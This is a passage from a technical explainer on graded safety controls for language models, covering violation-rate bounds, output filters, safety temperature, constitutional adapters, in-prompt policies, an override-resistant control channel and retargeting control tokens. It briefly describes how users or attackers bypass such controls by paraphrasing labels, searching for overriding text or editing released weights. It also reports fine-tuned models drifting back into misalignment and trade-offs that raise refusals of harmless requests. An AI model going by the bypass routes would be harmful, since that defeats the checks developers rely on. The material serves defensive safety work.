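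(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

No violations in 300 responses gives an upper bound of about 1% on the violation rate, and none in 3,000 gives about 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, a product that receives 100,000 harmful requests a day could produce 100 violations a day.

Comparing five levels weakens these bounds. Each has up to a 5% chance of being below the true rate, so the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 25%. A level is also more likely to be chosen if its sample happens to contain fewer violations than its true rate would predict. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by five and use a 99% bound for each level, as in the table above. With no violations, the bound is then about 1.5% for 300 responses and 0.15% for 3,000. Lowering these bounds to 1% and 0.1% takes 459 and 4,603 responses per level.

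The developer can avoid this correction by deciding in advance to test the levels from strictest to loosest and stop at the first failure. Each level can then use a 95% bound. The developer would choose a level that misses the target only if the first such level passed by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time. In the example, the 95% bounds for the limits at levels 3 and 4 are 0.35% and 0.65%, so the choice is the same.

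These calculations assume the responses are independent. Ten responses to each of 300 requests give less evidence than single responses to 3,000 requests, because responses to the same request tend to pass or fail together. The calculations also assume the judge finds every violation. If it finds only 80%, a bound of 0.1% on the violations it reports becomes 0.125% for all violations. Users who search for requests that get past the model aren't a random sample, so the developer has to test deliberate attacks separately.

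Any change to the model, its system prompt or its sampling settings can change the violation rate, so the developer should repeat the test after each change. In the example, each test takes 20,000 responses. If the developer trains the model on test requests it failed, those requests no longer give a fair estimate of the violation rate, so the developer should keep part of the test set out of training.

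### A threshold with a guaranteed average

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses a different statistical guarantee to set a threshold after training. A primary model scores several possible answers. If the best answer outscores the next by more than a margin λ, the system uses it. Otherwise, a more cautious model or a person chooses among the answers within λ of the top score. For example, if the scores are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the system uses the top answer when λ is 0.1, but passes the top two to the cautious model or person when λ is 0.3.

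Overman and Bayati set the margin with conformal risk control. They choose the smallest λ for which

(n × R + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where R is the average loss on n test examples, B is the largest possible loss and α is the developer's budget. If a violation counts as a loss of 1, then no violations in 300 examples allow a budget of 1/301, or 0.33%. This is lower than the 1% from the confidence bound because the guarantee is weaker. It covers the average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so a particular margin can still exceed the budget.

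The guarantee also requires that future requests resemble the test examples and that the loss on each example never rise as λ increases. An output filter meets the second condition, since a stricter threshold can only block more of the same responses. Requested levels may not meet it, because the model writes a new response at each level, and a stricter level sometimes produces a worse response to the same request. A developer can therefore use this method to set a filter's threshold, but confidence bounds are safer for choosing a requested level.

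### Adding an output filter

Requesting a level makes some responses more likely and others less likely, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a single response. A filter scores each finished response before the user sees it and rejects those above the threshold, though it can make mistakes too.

In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model as a filter with an adjustable threshold. The model generates reasoning and then a risk score from 0 to 100. The developer can use a threshold from the scoring guide (20 for strict moderation, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose) or choose the one that performs best on a small set of labeled examples.

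The test set contained 2,000 responses that human annotators, working with a language model, had sorted into five tiers of severity. Half were benign, and the other four tiers were equally common. The strict standard allowed only benign text, the moderate standard also allowed the next tier, and the loose standard allowed the next two. The share of unsafe responses was therefore 50% under the strict standard, 37.5% under the moderate and 25% under the loose.

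The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged responses that are unsafe with the share of unsafe responses that the filter flags. The first row is a calculation for comparison. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are filters trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Ding and colleagues chose a separate threshold on the filters' probabilities for each standard.

| Filter | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
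|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every response | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| WildGuard | 66.7 | 54.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| FlexGuard, thresholds from the guide | 75.8 | 83.2 | 77.0 |
| FlexGuard, thresholds from labeled examples | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |

WildGuard's first two F1 scores match those of a filter that flags everything, which is apparently what WildGuard did at its best thresholds. Moving the threshold helps little if the filter's ratings don't separate mild text from acceptable text. FlexGuard did better, but an F1 score near 80 still leaves many errors. If precision and recall are both 80%, one in five unsafe responses gets through.

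The developer can combine a filter with a requested level. If 0.4% of responses at the chosen level are violations and the filter catches 80% of them, violations that reach users make up 0.08% of responses. As in testing, it is safer for the filter to use a second scorer, because the training scorer may miss the remaining violations.

Scoring takes compute, and each rejected response also leads to either a refusal or another attempt. If the filter rejects 30% of responses, the model makes an average of 1.4 attempts per delivered response. If requesting a stricter level reduces rejections to 2%, the average falls to 1.02.

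### UpSafe°C's safety temperature

Besides control tokens, developers can change other settings after training. In *UpSafe°C*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) add a "safety temperature" between 0 and 1 to an existing model. They first find the three layers whose activations best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In each layer, they make three copies of the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, and train the copies on 1,000 harmful prompts with safe responses. They then use the same prompts and 915 harmless ones to train a small router, which sets how much the model uses the original block and the copies.

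At deployment, the program uses the temperature τ to adjust the router's scores. It adds (0.5 − τ) × C to the score of the original block and (τ − 0.5) × C/3 to the score of each copy, where C is a constant. At τ = 0.5 both terms are zero, so the router's own scores determine the mix. Higher temperatures favor the copies trained for safety. The program also rescales the scores so that the router mixes the blocks smoothly when τ is near 0.5 and puts nearly all the weight on one side, the original or the copies, at the ends of the temperature range.

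Sun and colleagues tested eleven temperatures, in steps of 0.1. Safety rose consistently with the temperature, and performance on knowledge, math and coding tests stayed largely stable, but the models refused more harmless questions. The table compares the original models with the modified ones at a temperature of 0.5, with safety averaged over four sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Safe responses, original | Safe responses, τ = 0.5 | Harmless questions answered, original | Harmless questions answered, τ = 0.5 |
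|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79% | 92% | 96% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 93% | 94% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 85% | 94% | 97% | 91% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 54% | 90% | 86% | 74% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 61% | 87% | 93% | 83% |

The same temperature made Qwen2.5 7B refuse many more harmless questions but had no such effect on Llama, so a developer has to test each model separately. The safety measure is also lenient. A judge rated the harm of each response from 1 to 5, and everything below 5 counted as safe. A drop from 4 to 2 therefore wouldn't change the measured safety, although it could matter a great deal to a developer with a threshold of 3.

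For Llama, the extra blocks increased the total number of parameters by 19.8% and the computation by 7.3%.

### Adapters with adjustable strength

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, adjust the strength of a small add-on to the model's weights. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 conversations and stories in which an AI follows principles from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. It also wrote a similar set based on a handbook about careful work with no ethical content. They trained one adapter on each set and subtracted the second from the first, which removed changes in style and format that both had learned. If ΔW is the difference, the deployed weights are

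W + α × ΔW

At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and at α = 1 the adapter has the same strength as in training. Neither set contained harmful requests or attacks.

In tests on Qwen3.5-4B at α = 1, the adapter raised the rate of successful defense against multi-turn attacks by about 30 percentage points. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 10 to 18 points, and performance on coding and tool use fell, while knowledge and math scores barely changed. Effects on three other model families were somewhat smaller and more variable.

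Lowet and Kurzeja varied the adapter's strength, α, and found a smooth trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. Against multi-turn attacks, the adapter gave a better trade-off at every strength than refusal steering, which pushes the model's internal activations toward refusal. Like a safety temperature, a setting of α doesn't correspond to a particular harm score, so the developer has to measure its effect.

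The adapter has about 426,000 parameters, roughly 0.01% of the model's size, so a provider could strengthen it for one suspicious session without affecting other users. Lowet and Kurzeja trained the adapter on the base model and moved it to the finished assistant without further training. That makes it easy to reuse when the assistant changes, though the developer still needs to repeat the safety test.

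In tests, a written safety instruction lost its effect when a long stretch of unrelated text separated it from an attack, while the adapter, which acts at every token, still worked. A control token at the start of a long conversation might lose its effect in the same way, so the fixed test set should include long conversations.

### Policies in the prompt

*Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a system that lets a developer describe the standard in words. During training, the model learns a fixed policy for critical risks, such as child sexual exploitation and biological weapons. The developer's policy, given in the prompt, defines other risk categories and specifies whether the model should comply with, redirect or reject requests in each. The model checks the fixed policy first. If no critical risk applies, it classifies the request under the developer's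 policy, states the required action and then responds.

Si and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on 5,361 requests from five risk categories absent from its training data. They randomly assigned each request a policy that required the model either to comply or to redirect the user to something constructive. The score is the response's helpfulness, from 0 to 1, made negative if the response is unacceptable.

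| Model | Policy says comply | Policy says redirect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | 0.885 | 0.228 | 0.557 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.541 | 0.309 | 0.425 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.486 | 0.309 | 0.398 |

PACT's advantage comes entirely from the permissive setting. It was much better than the other models at answering when the policy allowed it, but slightly worse at redirecting users. On a smaller public test with five realistic scenarios, it scored 0.680, about the same as the best competing model's 0.685.

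The drawback is extra text, because the model writes out its classification before every response. Leaving out this step reduced the average score from 0.557 to 0.234, so the developer can't simply drop it to save tokens. A classification error also leads directly to the wrong action.

A written policy differs from a harm level in that it controls which subjects the model may discuss rather than how severe the text may be. A medical service could use PACT to permit questions about drugs, but would still need to limit how dangerous the details are. It could define separate categories for mild and severe content, though Si and colleagues didn't test such categories.

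### A control channel that text cannot change

Control tokens and written policies normally share one input with the user's text, so a user can add text that counteracts them. Castillo and colleagues built a model with a separate input for control signals. Its encoder processes the signals, and its decoder reads the result while generating text but has no connection through which it could change the encoder's output.

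The signals describe the content of the next passage. Castillo and colleagues created them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They started with 65,536 features from Gemma 3 4B, removed those that were hard to interpret or had an unsuitable frequency, and merged similar ones. This left 844 groups, each with a written description. For each training passage, the encoder received a list of some groups that were present and some that were absent, with the rest unspecified.

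They also joined unrelated passages at 15% of the boundaries. At those boundaries, the preceding text was of little use for predicting what came next, so the model had to rely more on the signals. At deployment, the model predicts the signals for its next passage, and the developer blends this prediction with a target.

Castillo and colleagues compared their main model, Mancelle-3B, with Pythia-2.8B, which had a similar amount of pretraining, and with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, which had more than twenty times as much. A language model rated how clearly each response expressed a requested concept, from 0 to 2. Mancelle-3B scored about as high as Qwen and SmolLM3 did with written instructions, but its responses were of lower quality. A version of Pythia with extra training on following such instructions scored higher.

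The separate channel made the biggest difference when an adversary added text meant to remove the concept. The table shows how much of the concept score remained after an automated search for such text, and how many concepts a second, specially trained attacker removed.

| Method | Score remaining | Concepts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, target from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle-3B, target from a sentence | 88% | 1 of 33 |
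| Pythia, trained to follow an instruction in the prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia, trained on a list of features and levels in the prompt | 73% | 11 of 33 |

The last row is the closest to graded labels in ordinary text. With written instructions alone, Qwen kept only 26% of its score and SmolLM3 19%. Differences between the base models could explain some of the gap, so Castillo and colleagues also trained a 412-million-parameter version with the separate channel and an ordinary model of nearly the same size, using the same data and recipe for both. After the attacks, the version with the channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50, and the ordinary model scored at most 0.83. This is good evidence that the channel itself makes control harder to override.

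A developer can set the target with a one-sentence description. The program compares the sentence with the descriptions of the 844 groups, then applies a learned correction, because a group's description is a poor guide to its effect on the output. On new concepts, comparison alone gave targets with a similarity of 0.03 to those calculated from examples, where 1 is a perfect match. The correction raised this to 0.41. The resulting control was almost as robust as control based on examples, without needing that method's 144 examples per concept.

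This approach lets a developer control a wider range of features, but each signal only marks a feature as present or absent, not how strong it is. Castillo and colleagues tested 12 strengths for blending the target with the model's own prediction, but they didn't train the model on passages graded by severity or tie the strengths to harm scores. A developer could send ordered harm levels through the same kind of channel, but the experiments didn't test this.

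The channel also has drawbacks. Labeling took 5% to 10% of the compute budget, and would have taken about 50% of the pretraining compute if the model had seen each passage once instead of nearly ten times. Mancelle-3B scored 35.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 38.6% for Pythia. Castillo and colleagues attribute the small drop in benchmark performance to the repeated data.

### Who may set the level

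When a model runs on a provider's servers, the provider can add the control token where users can't edit it. The provider could set the loosest level available, let a business choose any level up to that limit for its product, and let users request only stricter levels. A record of each change would help the provider find which setting produced a harmful response.

The server also has to remove control labels from users' messages. This is easy if the labels are special vocabulary items, but if they are ordinary sentences, users can paraphrase them. The sentence labels that worked best for Li and colleagues are therefore harder to protect than the token labels that did slightly worse.

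An earlier model by Si and colleagues switches between modes according to a token in the system message, so its safety can depend heavily on who controls that token. On standard safety tests, 96.7% of its responses were safe in the protective mode, compared with 62.4% in a more permissive one. For PACT, Si and colleagues recommend limiting permissive policies to settings with institutional oversight and auditing the policies that customers write, especially in healthcare and education.

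A fixed policy can set a limit that customers can't change, but it needs testing. When requests triggered PACT's fixed policy, 99.4% of responses were safe on the researchers' own test and 83.3% on the public one. The second figure is very uncertain because it probably comes from only a dozen or so requests, but it shows that training a rule into the model doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

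Once a model's weights are released, anyone who runs it can bypass all of these restrictions by choosing the control token, leaving out the filter or the adapter, or setting the safety temperature to zero. Even the separate channel offers little protection. When Castillo and colleagues let an attacker write directly into the model's internal activations, most of the control disappeared.

Graded labels carry an additional risk because a model that can produce text at any requested level can also produce it at a harmful one. In the corpus of Prabhumoye and colleagues, 4.14% of the samples scored 0.5 or higher for toxicity. A model that matched this corpus without labels would produce such text about 4% of the time. Given the label for that range, a perfectly trained model would produce it every time, about 24 times as often.

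A developer who plans to publish the weights can reduce this risk by training only with upper limits on harm, or by filtering out all text above the highest level of harm they would ever accept. After filtering, the developer can't loosen the threshold past that level just by changing the request.

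## Changing what the levels mean when standards change

A developer can rely on a set of levels only while the developer still agrees with the scale behind it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the usual methods of training on human preferences fix those preferences when the data is collected and don't update them during deployment. Score labels have the same limitation, because the scorer applied one standard at one time. The developer's options depend on how the standard has changed.

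| Change in the standard | Example | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold moves from one cut to another | The limit drops from 0.3 to 0.2, and both are cuts | Requests a different level |
| The threshold moves to a point between cuts | The limit drops from 0.3 to 0.25 | Divides the stored scores again and retrains the labels |
| The ranking of harms changes | Coded threats now count as worse than mild swearing | Scores texts again and retrains the labels |

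A developer who kept the raw scores can move a cut fairly easily, because a program can relabel millions of texts without running the scorer again. Changing how the texts are ranked is harder, because no choice of cuts can correct the order of the old scores.

### A standard that no old level meets

Suppose the old scorer rated coded threats as slightly milder than swearing, but the new standard allows mild swearing and forbids coded threats. The developer checks the two mildest levels against the new standard and finds the following.

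| Old level | Texts | Unacceptable now | Acceptable now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 6,000 | 180 (3%) | 5,820 |
| Level 2 | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 1,600 |
| Both | 8,000 | 580 (7.25%) | 7,420 |

A model that has learned the old labels perfectly will break the new standard in 7.25% of its outputs if the developer allows both levels. Allowing only level 1 reduces this to 3%, but also excludes the 1,600 acceptable texts in level 2, more than a fifth of all acceptable texts. If the target is 1% and the higher levels have even higher violation rates, no old level meets it. Alternating between levels doesn't help, because the violation rate of a mixture lies between the rates of its parts.

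These counts don't prove that the ranking has changed. If the 180 unacceptable texts in level 1 all had old scores near the top of the level, a stricter cut would remove them. If they are spread evenly, cutting the level in half leaves 3,000 texts with 90 unacceptable ones, which is still 3%. The developer can check whether the stored scores are still useful by plotting the new verdicts against the old scores for a small sample.

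An output filter built for the new standard can help while the developer retrains the model on new labels. Suppose the filter catches 90% of violations and wrongly rejects 5% of acceptable texts. Of every 8,000 outputs from the two levels, 58 violations and 7,049 acceptable texts get through, so violations make up 0.8% of what users see. The filter rejects 11% of all outputs. It would need to catch only about 88% of violations to reach the 1% target. If the filter's scorer also supplies the new labels, its errors limit retraining in the same way, and a model that fits those labels perfectly would also produce 0.8% violations.

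### Retargeting step by step

Retargeting means fine-tuning the model so that an existing control token stands for the new standard. The developer rescores a sample of texts, fine-tunes on the new pairs of labels and texts mixed with old data to preserve everything that should stay the same, and then tests the model against both standards.

The sample should include many texts whose status has changed. In the example, 1,000 texts drawn at random from the two levels would include only about 73 newly unacceptable ones, and the rest would mostly repeat what the model has already learned. A judge model can quickly find likely candidates for people to check.

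Ordinary fine-tuning gives the model surprisingly little reason to learn the difference. If the new standard only removes the unacceptable 3% from level 1, then for every acceptable text

p(text | new level 1) = p(text | old level 1) / 0.97

A model that learns the new standard perfectly raises the log probability it assigns by −log 0.97, or 0.03 per text. If the model gives each token a probability of about 5%, a 200-token text has a log probability of about −600, so the gain is one part in 20,000. The gain is much larger for prompts that often lead to the forbidden text. If half the old responses to a prompt were coded threats, the gain is 0.69 per text. The developer should therefore collect many such prompts.

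The developer can also train on pairs, each with an acceptable response and an unacceptable one to the same prompt and label. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught language models new words and generally got better results from a loss of this type than from predicting the good responses alone. For a response y to a prompt x, let

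Δ(y) = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)

where p₀ is the model before training. With y₊ as the acceptable response and y₋ as the unacceptable one, the loss is

−log σ(β × [Δ(y₊) − Δ(y₋)]) − log σ(β × Δ(y₊))

where σ is the sigmoid function and β sets the strength of the comparison. The first term rewards the model for favoring the acceptable response more than it used to. The second rewards it for making that response more likely in absolute terms, which keeps the model from satisfying the first term by making both responses less likely.

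### Keeping the other levels in place

*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how models can keep learning, treats alignment to a moving target as a sum of two main parts. One is the loss for current preferences, and the other is a penalty for moving away from behavior that developers have already validated. For retargeting, this could take the form

loss = loss on new pairs + λ × KL(old model ‖ new model)

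where the developer calculates the second term only on prompts whose labels keep their meaning.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, tried to preserve refusals while fine-tuning models on other tasks. A weak penalty on changes to all tokens let the refusals erode, and a strong one stopped the model from learning the task. They therefore looked for words, such as "cannot" and "but", that a safety-trained model is more likely than its base model to use when responding to harmful requests. Raising the probability of 50 such words in the base model cut the success rate of harmful requests from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random words had almost no effect. Penalizing changes only to such words preserved safety better than earlier methods at similar task accuracy. The study used ordinary response words rather than control tokens, but its results support limiting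 the penalty to what should stay fixed.

Old data can protect the other levels in the same way, but the developer must leave out old examples of the label whose meaning is changing. If half the level 1 examples still follow the old standard, 1.5% of the texts with that label are unacceptable, and the model will miss the 1% target however well it learns.

After fine-tuning, the developer plots the requested-versus-measured curve twice, once with each scorer. The retargeted label should meet the new standard, while the untouched levels and the unlabeled mode should score as they did before. The untouched behavior needs checking because fine-tuning can change it too. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that learn a behavior where it is appropriate, such as handling data in a research setting, and then repeat it in a privacy-sensitive setting where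 it is wrong. A model that learns to allow swearing at level 1 could likewise start swearing when given no label.

Instead of changing the old token, the developer could train a new one for the new standard. The old token would keep its meaning, which makes it easy to compare the two standards on the same prompts, but the server would have to block the old token or replace it with the new one. If the developer reuses the old token, customers don't have to change their settings, but the developer should tell them that the same settings now produce different text.

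### How much of the model to change

The smallest update changes only the token's embedding. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), which proposed this method for new words, notes that if all other parameters are frozen, the model's output is identical whenever the word is absent. Retargeting a level this way would therefore leave behavior at the other levels unchanged, without any old data. The developer could also undo the change by restoring the old embedding.

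Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a 4-billion-parameter model. For each of seven concepts, they trained an embedding for one new word on 2,100 example responses to 700 questions. They then asked the model 100 other questions, each followed by "Give me a [new word] answer." They measured how far the new word moved the model's responses toward the training examples, as a fraction of the distance between its normal responses and those examples.

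| Concept | Distance covered by the new word | Distance covered by a written description |
|---|---|---|
| Short text | 105% | 110% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% |
| Long text | 36% | 39% |

The written descriptions came from asking the model what each new word meant and having another model summarize its answers.

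An adapter changes more of the model than embedding-only training does. LoRA, a common method, adds a small trainable matrix to some of the model's existing matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared LoRA with embedding-only training on Mistral 7B Instruct. They used the same 1,030 training examples for both methods, and taught the model either to give short answers or to write for children.

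| Method | Parameters trained | Average length of short answers | Child-friendliness, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 303 words | 3.0 |
| Written instruction | 0 | 55 words | 6.9 |
| New embedding | 4,096 | 53 words | 6.1 |
| Adapter | 3.4 million | 346 words | 5.7 |
| Training examples | | 41 words | 7.5 |

The adapter's average length is misleading because some of its answers repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Its median length was 75.5 words. Park and colleagues didn't look for the best adapter settings, which they acknowledge limits the comparison. Their results show that 4,096 numbers can be enough for simple requests, but not that an embedding generally works better than an adapter.

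They also asked for both qualities at once. The answers averaged 82 words and scored only 4.1 for child-friendliness, so the second word lost most of its effect. Hewitt and colleagues had more success when they trained three words together on examples that included combinations of them. A developer who uses separate labels for harm and length should therefore include both labels in the retargeting data.

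An adapter affects every input unless the program turns it off, so it needs the same checks on untouched levels as full fine-tuning. But it can keep both standards available. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes an adapter that keeps the old and new predictions in one model and lets the developer set the balance between them during use. A developer could use this to move gradually from the old standard to the new one, but a setting halfway between them wouldn't match any written standard.

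Updating all the weights gives the model the most flexibility to learn the new standard, but it also carries the greatest risk of changing other behavior. If the developer retrains only the embedding, later fine-tuning for another purpose can change what the label does even if the embedding stays the same, because the embedding's effect depends on the layers that process it.

### What a new embedding can reach

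With the other weights frozen, a new embedding can only produce behavior that the model can already show in response to some input. The results for long text fit this view. The new word covered 36% of the distance and the written description covered 39%, so two very different inputs reached a similar limit. An instruction-trained model can already produce short answers, refusals and flattery when asked.

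Retargeting by changing only an embedding works if the frozen model already distinguishes the newly forbidden text from other text and can act on that distinction. A model trained on many coded threats may well do so, even though its old labels didn't require it. But if people invent a new code word after training, changing the embedding of the level 1 token won't teach the frozen model what the word means. The model is unlikely to write the word unprompted, but a user can put it in the prompt, and the model may then continue as if it were harmless.

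Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, studied the same limit in a setting simple enough to work out exactly. They trained small models to predict coin flips. Each sequence came from a coin with a random chance b of landing heads, so the model had to estimate b from the flips so far. After h heads and t tails, the ideal belief about b is

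p(b | flips) ∝ bʰ × (1 − b)ᵗ

This curve has a single peak, at h / (h + t). A prefix of well-chosen flips can therefore concentrate the model's distribution over b near 0.2, but no prefix can put half the probability on 0.2 and half on 0.8, because that distribution has two peaks.

The researchers then froze the models and trained a prefix of six vectors, which don't have to match any real token. For a coin with b = 0.2, the trained prefix gave the best possible predictions, while no sequence of six real flips did. For the mixture of two coins, adapters and full fine-tuning reached the optimum, but no prefix did, even with 25 vectors.

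The new standard in the worked example accepts most of level 1 and most of level 2 but rejects a group of texts found in both. No position on the old scale gives that mixture, so a frozen model that has learned only to move its output up and down the scale can't produce it. An embedding with thousands of numbers can also move in other directions, but whether the frozen layers respond usefully to them has to be tested. The coin experiments don't settle this for large models. Genewein and colleagues did find that a trained prefix could make even an untrained Transformer predict the two-coin mixture quite well, so such vectors can do more than choose among behaviors the model learned in training.

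The way attention works imposes another limit. Attention is the step in which each token collects information from the tokens before it. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) restates an earlier result about what happens when a developer puts extra tokens in front of the input. For a single extra token, the output of the attention step becomes

(1 − α) × o + α × v

where o is the output without the extra token, v is that token's contribution and α is the share of attention it receives. Within one layer, the token can add more or less of v, but it can't change how the other tokens divide the remaining attention among themselves. The share α also tends to shrink as the input grows. If all tokens received equal attention, one control token would get about 1% in an input of 100 tokens and 0.01% in one of 10,000. A model trained with labels has probably learned to give them more than an equal share, but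 this is another reason to include long conversations in the test set.

Developers can predict with little effort whether an embedding will be enough by describing the new standard in the prompt and checking whether the frozen model follows it. Success is a good sign, but failure is less informative because an embedding can sometimes do what words and examples can't. In one test, Hewitt and colleagues wanted responses to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability than to a reference response. Five examples in the prompt achieved this 28% of the time, while a trained embedding did so 67% of the time.

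### Learning labels late

The closest evidence on changing all the weights comes from Korbak and colleagues, who tested whether a model can learn "good" and "bad" tokens after ordinary pretraining. They took models trained without labels on 50% or 90% of the 3.32 billion training tokens, then fine-tuned them with labels for about the number of tokens that remained. All the models therefore saw roughly the same amount of text and differed only in how much of it was labeled. The table shows the results for personal information, in detected items per character.

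| Training | Tokens with labels | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the start | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Labels for the second half | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| Labels for the last tenth | About 300 million | 0.0023 |

The two models that were given labels only during fine-tuning produced 1.4 and 1.8 times as much personal information as the model trained with labels from the start. Korbak and colleagues describe the advantage as two to three times, which is more than these scores imply. Neither fine-tuned model caught up on toxicity or Python style. The gap was wider under adversarial prompts. On personal information, the model with early labels took ten rounds of these prompts to reach the score that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

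Even the shorter fine-tuning run took up about a tenth of all training, which is long by normal standards. The new tokens' embeddings started as the average of the existing vocabulary's embeddings plus a little random noise, and the model's behavior and capability were both noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens of the run. At 200 tokens each, the 8,000 texts in the worked example would total only 1.6 million tokens.

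Retargeting an existing token should be easier to start than training a new one, because the model has already learned to use the token and training can begin from its old embedding. But retargeting also has to overwrite the token's old meaning, which wasn't necessary for the new tokens Korbak and colleagues used. Their experiment is therefore a reason to expect weaker control from late training, but it doesn't show how much weaker control would be after retargeting. Labels introduced late can still be useful. Cui and colleagues got useful quality labels from continued training after 12 trillion tokens, and Sam and colleagues found that the best starting point depended on how the developer used the tag.

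### Whether the old meaning comes back

A retargeted token could pass every test and still drift back toward its old meaning later. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining, a property they call elasticity. They treat a model as a way of compressing its training data, with limited room to store the patterns in each dataset. When further training adds a little new data, the fit to each earlier dataset worsens at a rate inversely related to its size:

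(loss of fit on the small dataset) / (loss of fit on the large one) ≈ (size of the large dataset) / (size of the small one)

If a model learned the old meaning of a label from 1 billion tokens and the new meaning from 10 million, this relationship would make the new meaning about 100 times more fragile. The theorem holds only up to a constant factor and depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, so the factor of 100 is a rough guide at best.

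Ji and colleagues tested the idea on Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B. They fine-tuned the models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the first examples started out better but got worse faster during the second round, before leveling off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

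This is weaker evidence for a spontaneous return than it may seem, because the second round of training deliberately taught the opposite behavior. It shows that a small amount of contrary data can quickly undo fine-tuning. A retargeted label could similarly revert to its old meaning if a later training set still contains texts with the old labels. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) links the reversion to training examples whose text differs most from what the aligned model would predict. A developer could search later training data for such examples and check whether their labels are out of date.

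Ordinary further training may do less damage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) continued to fine-tune models on harmless data meant to improve their capabilities. Over a substantial number of tokens, the models generally stayed as aligned as they were after post-training and didn't return to their level of alignment at the end of pretraining. The researchers report no sign of the elasticity that Ji and colleagues predict.

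A second round of fine-tuning can also replace the first. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) made three sizes of GPT-4.1 harmful by fine-tuning them on trivia or code data, then tried to reverse the effect with more fine-tuning. The second round partly or fully reversed the harm in every case except the smallest model trained on code, which became more harmful. The largest models recovered best, and the one trained on trivia returned almost to its original level.

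However, a model that behaves well on a test can still retain traces of earlier training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined models whose behavior had returned to the baseline after a first round of fine-tuning. They still gave higher probability to the text from that round than the base model did. In one run, the average log probability per token was −3.000 without the first round and −2.874 with 1,024 steps of it, or about 13% more probability per token. Part of this increase could come from general familiarity with film reviews, the text used in that test. But models with a longer first round also relearned the behavior faster. This would worry a developer who has retargeted a model, because a few old labels in a later dataset might restore the old meaning sooner than they could have taught it to a new model.

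### An experiment that would settle the question

It is hard to find a direct test in which researchers change what an existing graded control token means to match a new ranking of harms, though the experiment would not be complicated. The studies of new words add tokens that had no earlier meaning, and the studies of reversion change a model's general behavior instead of its response to a label.

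The researchers would pretrain a model with five harm levels from one scorer, then write a second standard that ranks some harms differently. They should confirm that the two standards differ enough to matter, for example by checking that no old level has a violation rate below 3% under the new standard. They would then retarget the token for level 1 with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 newly scored texts, with and without old data for the other levels, and compare the following models.

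| Model | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Old model with the new standard written in the prompt | Whether the model can already follow the standard |
| Old token with a new embedding, an adapter or all weights updated | How much of the model has to change |
| New token trained on the same data | Whether the old meaning gets in the way |
| Model pretrained with the new labels from the start | How well labels can work for this standard |

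For each model, the researchers would measure violations of the new standard with a scorer not used in training, and have people check a sample. To keep the 95% upper bound on the violation rate below a 1% target, a model could have at most 20 violations in 3,000 independent responses. The researchers would also have to measure how often the model writes the text that the new standard has made acceptable. Otherwise, a model that had only become more cautious would look like a success. They would also plot curves for the four untouched levels and for unlabeled output to see whether the change had affected them.

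To find out whether the old meaning returns, they would first fine-tune the retargeted models on harmless text without labels, such as math and code. If violations rise during this training, the old meaning is returning even though the training text doesn't teach it. They would also fine-tune the retargeted models on small numbers of texts with the old labels, starting with 10 and increasing to 1,000. The model pretrained with the new labels should get the same training for comparison, because any model will learn the old meaning from enough examples. If the retargeted model needs 50 examples to return to a violation rate of 3% and the other model needs 500, retargeting did not fully remove the old meaning.

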